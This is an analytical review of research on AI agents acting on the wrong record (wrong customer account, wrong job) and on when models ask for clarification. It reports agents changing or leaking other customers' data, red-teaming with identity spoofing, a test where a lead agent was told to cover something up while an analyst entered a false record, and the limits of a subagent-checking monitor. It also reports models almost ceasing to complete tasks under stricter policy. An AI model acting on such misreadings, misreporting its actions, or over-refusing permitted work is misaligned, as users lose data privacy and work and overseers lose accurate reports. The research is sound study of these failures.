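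Thirteen older agents ran the tasks with another model playing the customer. The table covers the runs where the customer could give their street address if asked. A wrong-account write means the agent changed the other customer's records or used their payment method. A leak means it told the user something found only in the other customer's data, such as an order number or an email address. Zhao and colleagues separately counted cases where the agent named only the other customer's street, over the 79 tasks where that street appeared nowhere in the user's own records.

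| Lookup tool | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Named the other street | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no second customer | None possible | None possible | None possible | 66.0% |
| Original tool, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Original tool, average of both storage orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| All matching accounts, average | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
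| All matches with partly masked addresses, average | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With the original tool, things went wrong only when the other customer came before the user in the database. In those conversations, agents typically greeted the user by name and read out the other customer's details, and in about a quarter they changed the other customer's account. In a version where the user had only the original task instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same in 11 and 7 of their 40 conversations.

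When the search returned all matching accounts, these two models stopped writing to the wrong one, but they often couldn't finish the task. They usually asked for an email address, which the simulated customer didn't have. One model completed only 2 of the 40 tasks, and the other completed 9. The older agents tended to open both profiles to tell the accounts apart, and then repeated some of what they had read.

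After the addresses were masked, the leak came from the agent's question instead. The tool returned entries such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street", and agents asked the user which was theirs. A restricted offer like this is usually helpful, but it gives away private information when the candidates are other people's accounts.

The street check leads to a restricted request instead. If two customers match, the tool returns an error stating that a street address is required. The agent asks the user for it, and the tool returns an account only if the street matches one. The agent never receives the other customer's details, so it can't reveal them or choose the wrong account. Because the absence of wrong writes and leaks follows from the design, the experiment had to establish whether agents could still do their work. They completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer.

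A question helps only if its answer can distinguish between the candidate accounts. The two newest models made 14 changes to wrong accounts after raising a doubt about the account. None followed an answer that singled out the changed account, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have done so. Making the policy stricter didn't remove the need for better questions. When Zhao and colleagues added the note about other matches and a rule that such a match doesn't identify the user, the two models almost stopped completing tasks. Even with just one customer, the number they completed fell from 67 out of 80 to 2.

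The street check also has limits. The simulated customers always knew their street and told the truth about it. Anyone who knows a customer's name, zip code and street would pass, so a real shop would need another way to authenticate users. If a father and son shared a name and address, both would match and the tool would return an error. The design also both specifies which detail to ask for and withholds the accounts until the user gives it. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether an agent told to ask for the street would do as well if it received all the accounts.

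### Lookup tools in practice

To find out how often tools hide matches, Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini Flash model classify the source code of 418 lookup tools. These came from agent toolkits, benchmarks, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that limit how many results they return, 85, or about 40%, didn't indicate when there were more. For 73 of these, the underlying service did indicate it, but the tool discarded that information. For example, the payment company Stripe marks an incomplete list of customers with a flag called "has_more", but the tool for listing customers dropped the flag.

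Two customers with the same name would still normally both appear in the results, because 79 of the 85 tools return at least ten records. Problems would arise only with more common names. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned a single match for a description that several records could fit, and three of those were in benchmarks. The retail experiment shows how much damage this kind of tool can do, but it was rare in the survey. The researchers chose the toolkits and servers by hand, so the percentages don't describe lookup tools in general.

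Longer lists help only if agents read to the end of them. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied logs from a program that shortens overlong tool responses before they reach coding agents. Agents could request the next part of a shortened response, but in these logs they never did. The logs come from a single program, the researchers could not confirm the finding elsewhere, and the agents may not have needed the next part each time. By contrast, the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment always fetched the second record. Those models had a short result with an exact count and one obvious thing to look up, whereas a coding agent may receive hundreds of items in the middle of a long job.

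Petrova and colleagues also tested whether the order of results matters. They gave five models a software problem and a list of files that included the right one. Putting the right file at the top in about 70% of cases instead of 50% changed the models' accuracy by less than three percentage points. The prompt told the models to ignore the order, so this result may understate the order's influence. In the retail experiment, the tool returned only one account, so the storage order determined which account the agent saw. Whether the right record reaches the agent at all therefore matters most. In Petrova and colleagues' larger set of 500 problems, a keyword search missed the right file 44% of the time, and asking for more pages of the same search would not have helped.

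*WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, reports a similar failure. Its search tools return at most five results, as their descriptions state. When a calendar search returned exactly five events, models assumed there were no others and stopped looking. Evidently, an agent can read a tool's description at the start of a task and easily disregard it when the results arrive.

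The warning is better placed in the result itself. Every tool response in *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, includes the page number, the total number of pages and whether more remain. MCP has no standard field to mark a tool's result as incomplete, and Zhao and colleagues propose adding one. The newest models would probably benefit, since they looked further whenever a count showed there was another record. Many older agents ignored the count, so a tool whose results are used for an irreversible action should either list the competing records or check a distinguishing detail before it returns any.

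## Why language models guess instead of asking

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, many older agents cancelled one of Sophia Silva's two reservations after the search had shown that there were two. They could have asked the user at any point which one to cancel. Most explanations for why they didn't ask are about how developers train the language model inside the agent. The studies behind these explanations mostly use chat, quizzes and games instead of agents with tools, and mostly test models from 2023 to 2025. The studies are therefore better evidence of where the habit of guessing comes from than of how a current agent will behave.

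### Training on preferred replies

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to measure how often models try to establish shared understanding, known as grounding. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English teaching and persuading someone to donate money. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and told it to write the next message in that role. This paired each of that person's messages with one the model wrote from the same history. GPT-4 then identified which messages contained clarification questions, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already understood) or simple acknowledgements such as "I see".

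GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these. That figure weights all three kinds equally, but only clarification questions settle what somebody meant. People rarely asked those either. Teachers asked one in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model. Emotional supporters asked one in 3.1% of theirs, and the model asked none.

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two standard stages: supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies, and preference training, where it learns to favour the kind of reply that raters chose over another. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and measured how closely each version matched the human supporters in when it used the three kinds of message. The first stage made no clear difference. During the second, agreement with the humans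 declined for all three kinds as training progressed, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89. One reason may be that questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, which made a question a mild sign of a worse reply.

In the Mistral experiment, preference training worsened the timing of clarification questions but didn't clearly make the model ask less often. It asked one in about 0.5% of messages before the training and 0.9% after, a difference too small to mean anything. Another set of models, trained on ratings from real people, did use the three kinds of message less after preference training, by 7% or 12% on average depending on the method. Telling a model to ask didn't fix the timing. When instructed to, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters, and its few clarification questions matched theirs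 slightly worse than chance.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns in two sets of real conversations with AI systems, WildChat and Bing Chat, and in MultiWOZ, a set in which a person plays the assistant. The AI systems clarified in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues present this as a failure by the AI systems to take the initiative, but the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

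The difference was larger in users' replies, where corrections and rewordings made up about 23% of turns with AI systems and 7% with human assistants. The AI systems also gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants. The human assistants asked just as rarely but left much less to correct, perhaps because their tasks were easier to get right. The three sets of conversations cover different things, and the researchers warn against comparing them too directly.

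### A question has no answer in it

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that raters prefer replies without questions because of how ratings are usually collected. A rater sees the conversation so far and chooses between candidates for the next reply. A clarification question looks incomplete beside a full answer, even if the answer depends on a guess about what the user meant.

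Suppose a user asks a question about football, and half the people who ask it mean American football while the other half mean soccer. An answer about soccer satisfies half of them. If the model asks "Which sport do you mean?", it satisfies nobody at first but can satisfy everyone once they reply. When raters score the clarifying question before the model has written that follow-up answer, their ratings don't reflect the benefit of asking.

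To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues simulated several users who had asked the same thing but wanted different answers. They had each user reply to the model's question, then scored the question by how many users got the answer they wanted. They trained three small models this way and compared them with models trained using a scorer that had learned from 3.8 million ratings of single replies. All the models in this table asked a question every time. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted.

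| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Examples, then ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Examples, then ratings after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies did little to improve the models' questions, and made them slightly worse in one model. Ratings that took the user's reply into account improved the questions in all three models. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating affects what a model learns about questions. Zhang and colleagues also speculate that human raters mark questions down, but these results aren't direct evidence of that. The preference data that Shaikh and colleagues examined in 2023 fit the speculation, though those preferences were synthetic.

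Learning to ask good questions was also easier than learning when to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let a version of Llama 2 choose between answering and asking a clarifying question, its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time. Asking equally often but at random would have matched them 52.1% of the time.

### Learning from other people's conversations

Even perfect transcripts of human conversation may be a poor guide to when to ask. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, argue that a model trained on them is like an overhearer, Clark's term for someone who hears a conversation but has no right to take part. The speakers check understanding with each other, but an overhearer has to guess what they meant. In one of their examples, Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside, and Bob says, "Building what?" The transcript records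 his question but not what he failed to hear or understand. It also records only Bob's response, though someone else might have said "I saw that" instead.

Madureira and Schlangen ran a small test with CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip art picture and the other tries to reproduce it. They picked 90 moments from recorded games, half of which were moments when the original player had asked for clarification. Three people read the conversation up to each moment and decided whether they would ask. Their rates of asking ranged from 36% to 85%. Agreement among the three averaged 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and fell to 0.06 when the original player was counted as a fourth judge. On a standard measure of how well they predicted the original player's questions, the three averaged 0.51, about what coin tosses would score on this sample.

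If people reading the transcript can't tell when the player asked, a model has little pattern to copy. Questions are also rare, which makes this worse. Requests for clarification made up about 11% of messages from the CoDraw players who were following instructions, and only 2% to 4% of those from the teachers, emotional supporters and MultiWOZ assistants. Their timing is also hard to predict, so a question is unlikely to come next at almost any point. A model that favours likely continuations would ask even less often than the people in its training data.

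Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge that three annotators and one game are weak evidence for a general claim. They also note that Shaikh and colleagues found much higher agreement between people, about 0.48, in emotional support conversations. Developers now train agents by trial and error as well as on transcripts, so overhearing is only part of how current models learn.

However, putting a model into the conversation doesn't make it behave like a participant. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, repeated Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matching task with typed messages and pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. Either a person or GPT-5.2 filled each role, director and matcher, for four rounds. The accuracy of human pairs rose by about four percentage points a round while they used fewer and fewer words. Pairs of models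 lost about five points a round and didn't use significantly fewer words. Human matchers with a model as director did worst, losing about 15 points a round.

Some of the failure may come from poor vision or too little computation, because similar baskets are hard to tell apart and Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning so that it would reply quickly. But poor vision alone would not explain why accuracy fell from round to round as the partners described the same baskets again.

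### Committing to an answer too early

People often give instructions in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects models by splitting up complete instructions from existing tests. One arithmetic problem begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user adds only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and tool calls.

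When models received an instruction in separate pieces over several turns, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction explained little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces for two models, and in both, two pieces were enough to cause the drop.

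On tool calls, the task closest to an agent's work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 95 to 33 and GPT-4.1's fell from 95 to 63. The test was lenient in one respect, because the conversation ended in success as soon as the model answered correctly, even if it had already given several wrong answers.

The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores on good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between those and scores on bad runs (the 10th percentile) grew by 112%. The researchers attribute this partly to the models proposing a complete solution before they had the details, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their own earlier attempts.

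A test of GPT-4o supports this. The model scored 91% on four of the tasks when the pieces came as a list in one message, but 77% when the same list came at the end of a conversation that had already revealed the pieces one at a time. The final message held everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the score.

An agent can commit to a referent in the same way. If a user asks it to move "the launch", it may assume this means the internal meeting and keep that interpretation even when the user mentions two messages later that the customers are coming. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a similar failure in reasoning problems, where models invent a missing premise and continue from it. The paper proposes training them to pause.

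*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the models are at fault, and attributes the drop to a gap between what the user intends and what the model takes the user to intend. It reports that a method that narrows this gap recovers much of the lost performance. The two accounts partly agree, since Laban and colleagues also found that the models kept most of their ability. The simulated conversations were also slightly unfair, because nobody told the models that more information was coming. A person who hears "How long before Jay's ready?" knows that something is missing, but someone who receives an apparently complete request for code may reasonably start writing it.

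Early trouble seems to lead to more trouble in real conversations. In the WildChat logs, Shaikh and colleagues found that the chance of a user correcting or rewording something rose from 12% to 30% if the user had just done so. Some of this increase is probably because some requests are hard regardless of what the model does.

### Going along with the user

A model may also accept a user's false assumption. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that, in tests, models including GPT-4 consistently complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, even though they had the knowledge needed to object. Researchers call this excessive agreeableness sycophancy.

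A medical request based on a mistake is quite different from a request with an ambiguous name. The closest evidence about agents comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the false statement "There is only one" made older agents more likely to cancel a reservation, while the false statement "It is empty" made them less likely to delete a folder. If agreeableness were the whole explanation, both statements should have had the same effect.

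Models also don't believe everything people tell them. Psychologists call it epistemic vigilance when people keep track of where information comes from to judge whether to trust it. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and Oktar, 2025) found that models have at least a basic sensitivity to other people's motives. That is of limited use here, because a user who believes there is only one reservation has no motive to mislead anyone. The agent would need to consider what the user is in a position to know, and none of these studies tested that directly. This cause has the least evidence of all those proposed.

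### Unaware, or aware and answering anyway

Any of these causes could lead a model to guess, either because it registers only one interpretation or because it registers several and chooses one without mentioning the rest.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes all the correct answers to a question from those that a particular model can produce. "Who played Annie?" has several correct answers, because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. A model that can produce only one of the names has no alternatives to ask about, even though the question is still ambiguous. Larger and more capable models produced more of the correct answers, so they should more often be able to ask which one the user means. An agent's candidate set is similarly limited, but by the search as well as by the model.

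Several studies suggest that older models often had the alternative interpretations available but answered without asking which one was meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, the models nearly always did. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When the models were instead asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

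The gap is real but smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the models tended to call questions ambiguous whether they were or not, so they were much worse at recognising clear questions. A model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will score well on ambiguous questions even if it can't tell them from clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and identified no more than 27% of the ambiguous questions. The prompt also told the models to answer, which did little to encourage them to ask for clarification.

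Su and Cardie also found that when they supplied Wikipedia passages along with a question, the models gave more correct answers but asked even less often. They suggest that the passages act as a sign that the question has an answer. A search that returns a single record might have the same effect on an agent.

Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, come closest to the problem of the wrong referent. They wrote 500 questions about photographs in which "the" was misleading, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture of three buses, and avoided cases where one object clearly stood out. They sorted the replies into three groups:

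- Explicit replies asked which one the questioner meant or described several of them.
- Implicit replies described one but said which, as in "The bus in the middle is blue", so the questioner could notice a mistake.
- High-risk replies described one as if there were no others, as in "The bus is red".

Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their replies explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity. GPT-4o did best among the models, at 43.3%, while the LLaVA and Qwen models gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time. When people acknowledged the ambiguity, they asked a question about half the time and otherwise described several objects, whereas the models only described several objects and never asked.

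Testoni and colleagues then told the models to explain their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o mentioned more than one possible referent in 69% of its explanations, yet no model acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. This suggests that a model can mention the alternatives in its reasoning but omit them from its answer. A user could still read them in the explanation, but an agent that reasons this way before making a tool call passes only its final choice to the tool.

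The models chose which object to describe for reasons that had little to do with the questioner. When the three models the researchers examined described a single object, they chose the largest or the one nearest the centre about 77% of the time, compared with 45% to 52% for a random choice. In a second set of pictures, each showing two people, the researchers asked questions such as "What is the assertive person wearing?" The models mostly described the person who fitted a stereotype, for instance by assuming that the assertive person was the man.

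### When people don't ask either

People don't always ask when a reference is unclear. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 recorded conversations from a building game set in a Minecraft-like world. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks. The researchers looked at how human builders and several language models handled phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end".

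The human builders asked no relevant questions about the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game world. Llama 3.3, the largest model, asked five, and most of the others asked between one and three. In one game, the architect told the builder to place "the previous one" on each side. The human builder went ahead, learned that it was "not the one you just placed", fixed the mistake and asked "like that?" A model given the same instruction asked which of two places the architect meant.

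However, the models were told that they "MUST include a question" if anything might be unclear, and the required reply format had a space for one. One prompt also included an example of asking which blue block the architect meant. The result shows that models can ask a relevant question about a reference when told to, not that they do so by default. A single person judged which questions were relevant, and the numbers are very small.

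Madge and colleagues also explain why it was mostly sensible for the human builders not to ask about ambiguous phrases. Many of these phrases elsewhere in the conversations were remarks like "that's perfect", where it made no difference what "that" was. The builders did ask questions when the task itself was unclear, for example about the colour of the blocks, and more than three-quarters of the conversations contained at least one clarification question. They also built something and then checked it by asking "like this?", which none of the models did. If it was wrong, they could remove the blocks while the architect watched.

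People acknowledged almost every ambiguity in the photographs but asked about none of those 16 phrases in the building game. This difference makes sense if people ask when they won't easily be able to correct a mistake later. Someone answering a single question about a photograph may not get a second turn, while a builder gets one every few seconds.

How often models ask therefore doesn't show that they ask too little. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified no more often than AI systems did, and the human builders asked about fewer ambiguous phrases than most of the models. The complaint is much stronger for an agent with two matching records, no reason to prefer either, and an action it can't undo. The builders' method of acting first and then asking "like this?" fails there, because the agent may already have deleted the wrong account. Guessing isn't inevitable even then, since the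 newest models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment stopped whenever a count revealed a second record.

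## References passed between agents and across long tasks

Phrases such as "the old version", "my branch" and "that customer" identify a specific thing only in context. "My" depends on who is speaking, and "old" on which other versions exist. An agent that receives such a phrase without its context has to work out again what it refers to, and may choose a different record even if everyone before it understood the phrase correctly. Agents lose context when one briefs another, when a summary replaces a long history, and when several people and agents share a channel.

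### Briefings, summaries and shared channels

When a main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, the subagent often starts without the conversation behind its instructions. Suppose a user who has been discussing one branch writes "tidy up my branch", and the main agent passes on those words. The subagent could take "my" to mean the user's, the main agent's or its own, and each may own a branch in the same repository.

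The subagent also has little reason to suspect a mistake. Anthropic points out that inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. If the main agent has guessed that "my job" is job 48213, the subagent receives an order to cancel job 48213, just as if the user had typed the number. Claude Code therefore has a separate model check the task when the main agent delegates it, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task, and this check can block the hand-off. Another check reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back, but it can only attach a warning.

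The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. If the user never mentioned job 48213, the checking model can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. It can block the cancellation because the user didn't name that job, but it can't confirm that the job is the right one.

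Summaries cause similar trouble within a single agent. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the surrounding software may replace older messages with a summary. Suppose a user with two drafts of a launch document says "leave the old version alone", and the agent then writes a third. If the summary keeps the user's phrase but not the file name, "the old version" could mean either of the first two drafts. A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. An agent that assumed "that customer" was account 7731 may record only the number and lose the messages that showed a second candidate. Models already tend to stick with early guesses in long chats, and in this case the summary has also removed the evidence against the guess.

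OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, prompts an agent to save important information before the software compresses the agent's history. The agent may not yet know which details will matter. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it by email or on Discord, a chat service.

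In one case, a researcher called Natalie gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email and suggested resetting the whole email account. Natalie confirmed when Ash asked her to, and Ash lost access to its mail. Ash's mistake was about whose approval counted. It was not a wrong-referent action, because Natalie had approved the reset. Asking for confirmation doesn't protect an account if the agent asks someone who has no authority over it.

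The case studies also include identity spoofing, in which someone poses as another person. An agent that mistakes an impostor for its owner will probably take "my files" to mean the owner's files. In a milder example from the start of the study, the researchers told agents to send greetings to lab members but gave them only the members' names. Some agents failed to find the right address, and the researchers corrected them on Discord. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often they occur, and their set-up went against OpenClaw's advice that its agents aren't meant for several users.

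### Overhearers and new partners

In an experiment published in 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether people who overhear a conversation understand it as well as those taking part. Pairs of people talked freely while matching cards, much as in the tangram experiment, and overhearers who heard every word tried to match the same cards. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Matchers who could talk to their partners were nearly perfect, while overhearers matched about 80% of the cards in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. A separate group of overhearers, whose recordings began with the third round, matched only 68% to 73%, even when they could stop and restart the tape.

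An overhearer hears only as much description as the speaker's partner needed. The overhearers who joined late had also missed the rounds in which pairs usually agree on short names for the cards.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, looked at the same problem from the speaker's side. They put 96 students into groups of three. A director went through the 12 tangram figures six times with one partner, then six more times with a second partner who had spent the first half of the session in one of four ways:

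- Side participants sat at the director's table and watched in silence.
- Video watchers saw the director's figures and heard the conversation from the next room.
- Bystanders sat in the same room and heard everything but couldn't see the figures.
- Newcomers did an unrelated task elsewhere.

The director knew which of these the second partner had been. The table shows what happened when the partner changed. Definite references are phrases like "the person climbing the stairs" or "stair climber", as opposed to "someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs".

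| Second partner | Words per figure, last trial with first partner | Words per figure, first trial with second partner | Seconds for that trial | Definite references in that trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 | 86% |
| Video watcher | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 | 50% |
| Bystander | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 | 18% |
| Newcomer | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 | 10% |

Directors used even more words with bystanders than with newcomers, although bystanders had heard all the short names. Hearing a figure called "the stair climber" is little use to someone who has never seen which figure it is. Video watchers had seen which figure each name referred to, so they had the same information as side participants, but directors were still less willing to rely on it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that people are more confident of sharing common ground with someone who was part of the conversation.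 The comparison between video watchers and side participants rests on eight groups in each condition, and the video watchers came from a different university, although their groups had been about as fast as the others with the first partner.

The error rate was 2.3% and did not differ significantly between the four conditions. All the second partners could ask questions, so missing the earlier conversation meant they needed more time and words. Schober and Clark's overhearers were less accurate because they couldn't ask questions.

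A subagent that receives a transcript but can't ask questions is in the overhearer's position. If it doesn't also get the records that the user and the main agent were looking at, it is closer to the bystander. If the transcript starts halfway through, the subagent resembles the late overhearers and will probably do worst on short names that the user and the main agent have stopped explaining. Rereading may help less than expected, since being able to pause the tape didn't make up for the late overhearers' disadvantage. Letting the subagent question the main agent should help more, and needn't disturb the user. But the main agent can only pass on what it knows, so a question won't expose the main agent's own wrong guess unless it goes back and checks.

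The analogy is limited because tangram figures have no names, whereas a transcript may contain the file path or job number, in which case the subagent doesn't have to infer what a reference means.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models as overhearers. The models read transcripts of ten pairs of people matching pictures of dogs or baskets, and had to pick out the ten targets, in order, from 13 pictures. The original matchers had made no errors. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models did not exceed 43%. None improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair, although human overhearers had. These models are now old, and some of their errors probably came from failing to tell two baskets apart, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current agent would follow a transcript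 about named files.

### Failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study of hand-offs. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents held separate documents and could communicate only by messages. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents delegated work, they often changed the conditions attached to it, for example by dropping a price ceiling or widening an approval.

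The agents also lost track of which of them had which documents. In the legal tasks, a lead agent would ask a colleague to analyse a document that only the lead had. Some colleagues objected. One began its reply by noting that its workspace contained a single email, and listed five other sources it did not have. Others answered from what the briefing implied without mentioning that they had never seen the document, so the lead received an answer that appeared to be based on it. These agents often failed to account for what a colleague had seen, whereas human directors in the tangram task adjusted to what a new partner had seen.

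In the runs Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim only when the procedure required it. If this holds for identifiers, agents will keep passing on a wrong one until the task ends. Noticing a conflict didn't always resolve it. In one security exercise, an analyst agent's own records showed that the compromised machine was "vpn-gw-2", while the lead reported isolating "vpn-gw-1". The analyst objected, but the lead refused to change the target. The analyst then described the conflict in its written account but still entered "vpn-gw-1" as the isolated machine. This was a test of deception, because the researchers had instructed the lead to cover something up, but the analyst would have faced much the same choice if the lead had made a mistake.

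The researchers tagged most of these failures automatically, checked the consequential ones by hand, and make no claim about how common each is. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) do give frequencies in an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They examined 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents did, from seven popular frameworks for running several models together. They put failure to ask for clarification at 6.8% and loss of conversation history at 2.8%. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Both categories cover much more than references, and a wrong binding that nobody noticed might not appear in either.

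Adding more agents doesn't reliably correct an early mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates between open models about medical, financial and other questions. Of 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, 94.9% included a failure to recover or correct something, which is unsurprising given how the researchers selected them. Errors also occurred in 91% of 500 successful debates, but a wrong framing persisted through the discussion in only 8% of them, compared with 60% of the failed ones. Teams of copies of one model had more trouble recovering than mixed teams, perhaps because the copies shared blind spots. The agents in these debates didn't have to choose a customer or a file, but a wrong referent is the sort of early assumption that later agents build on, and a second copy of the same model may well accept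 it.

### Do models build shared names?

Human pairs in the tangram experiment settled on short names, but the pairs of models that Zeng and colleagues tested on baskets did not. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that usually pick the right figure would settle on short names. The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 models play a tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs.

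The models picked the right figure in 95% of rounds, and people did so in 99.8%. By late in the session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the models still used about 90%. Where people said something like "the batman", a model would describe a "lime-green three-pronged crown" on a low rectangle with a notch.

Nearly every turn the models wrote contained wording that both partners used, apparently because they were copies of one model and would have used the same words with any partner, not because they had agreed on names. The researchers compared rounds from different pairs that were describing the same figure at a similar stage. The overlap between models that had not been paired was just as high, at 98%, while the overlap between humans who had not been paired almost disappeared.

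The comparison between models and people isn't entirely even. Each session between models ended as soon as one of them revealed the figure's label, so models referred to each figure fewer than two times on average, while people did so about four times. The task also didn't reward brevity. But the models' failures became more common in later rounds, when a shared history should have helped.

Long descriptions may be fine for hand-offs, since a newcomer can understand "the three-pronged crown" more easily than "the batman". Developers can also train models to be briefer. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) uses simulated games that reward success and penalise long messages. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) has the same aim and includes a test that uses the names of everyday items instead of pictures. Such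 training might help two agents that work together for days. But a subagent they brief on the third day would be a late overhearer who missed the earlier exchanges, so it would need the full description or, better, the identifier.

### Passing the identifier and its evidence

An agent can have the right identifier and fail to pass it on. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' sales tasks, a coordinator obtained the number and conditions of a legal approval but never sent them to the agent in charge of the customer system. The final entry lacked both the evidence of the approval and its conditions.

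Suppose a main agent wants a subagent to cancel a job. "Cancel the user's stuck job" would make the subagent search again, perhaps with a different result. "Cancel job 48213" avoids that, but gives the subagent no way to notice a mistake. This invented briefing includes the evidence as well:

> Cancel job 48213 on the research cluster. At 10:42 the user, whose account is mreyes, wrote "cancel my job, the one that's stuck". At 10:43 I listed all three jobs that mreyes owns. Job 48213 has made no progress since 08:15, 48190 has finished, and 48207 is running normally. The user has not confirmed the job number. Look up 48213 before you cancel it. If mreyes does not own it, or it is no longer stuck, stop and tell me. Do not choose another job.

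The number identifies the record the main agent means. The subagent can check that record against the user's exact words, and the other two jobs show what the main agent ruled out and why. Without the sentence about confirmation, the subagent would assume the number came from the user. The same note would also work in a summary that an agent writes for itself to read a few hours later.

None of these studies compared briefings with and without such evidence, so its benefit is a reasonable guess. The instruction to look the job up again is most likely to fail, because agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs checked things only when the procedure made them. A cancellation tool that required the owner's name and rejected mismatches would be more dependable. Neither safeguard would help if the user meant a stuck job on another cluster, because everything in the briefing would still be true.

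## How tests measure misread requests in tool-using assistants

Researchers can count how often agents misread requests only if they know what each user meant, and real users rarely record this. Most tests therefore use invented users and tasks. Researchers fill a database with records such as emails or reservations and give the agent tools to search and change them. They write a request, choose a target that the agent can't see, and usually have another language model play the user and answer the agent's questions. When the run ends, a program or another model scores what the agent did against the target.

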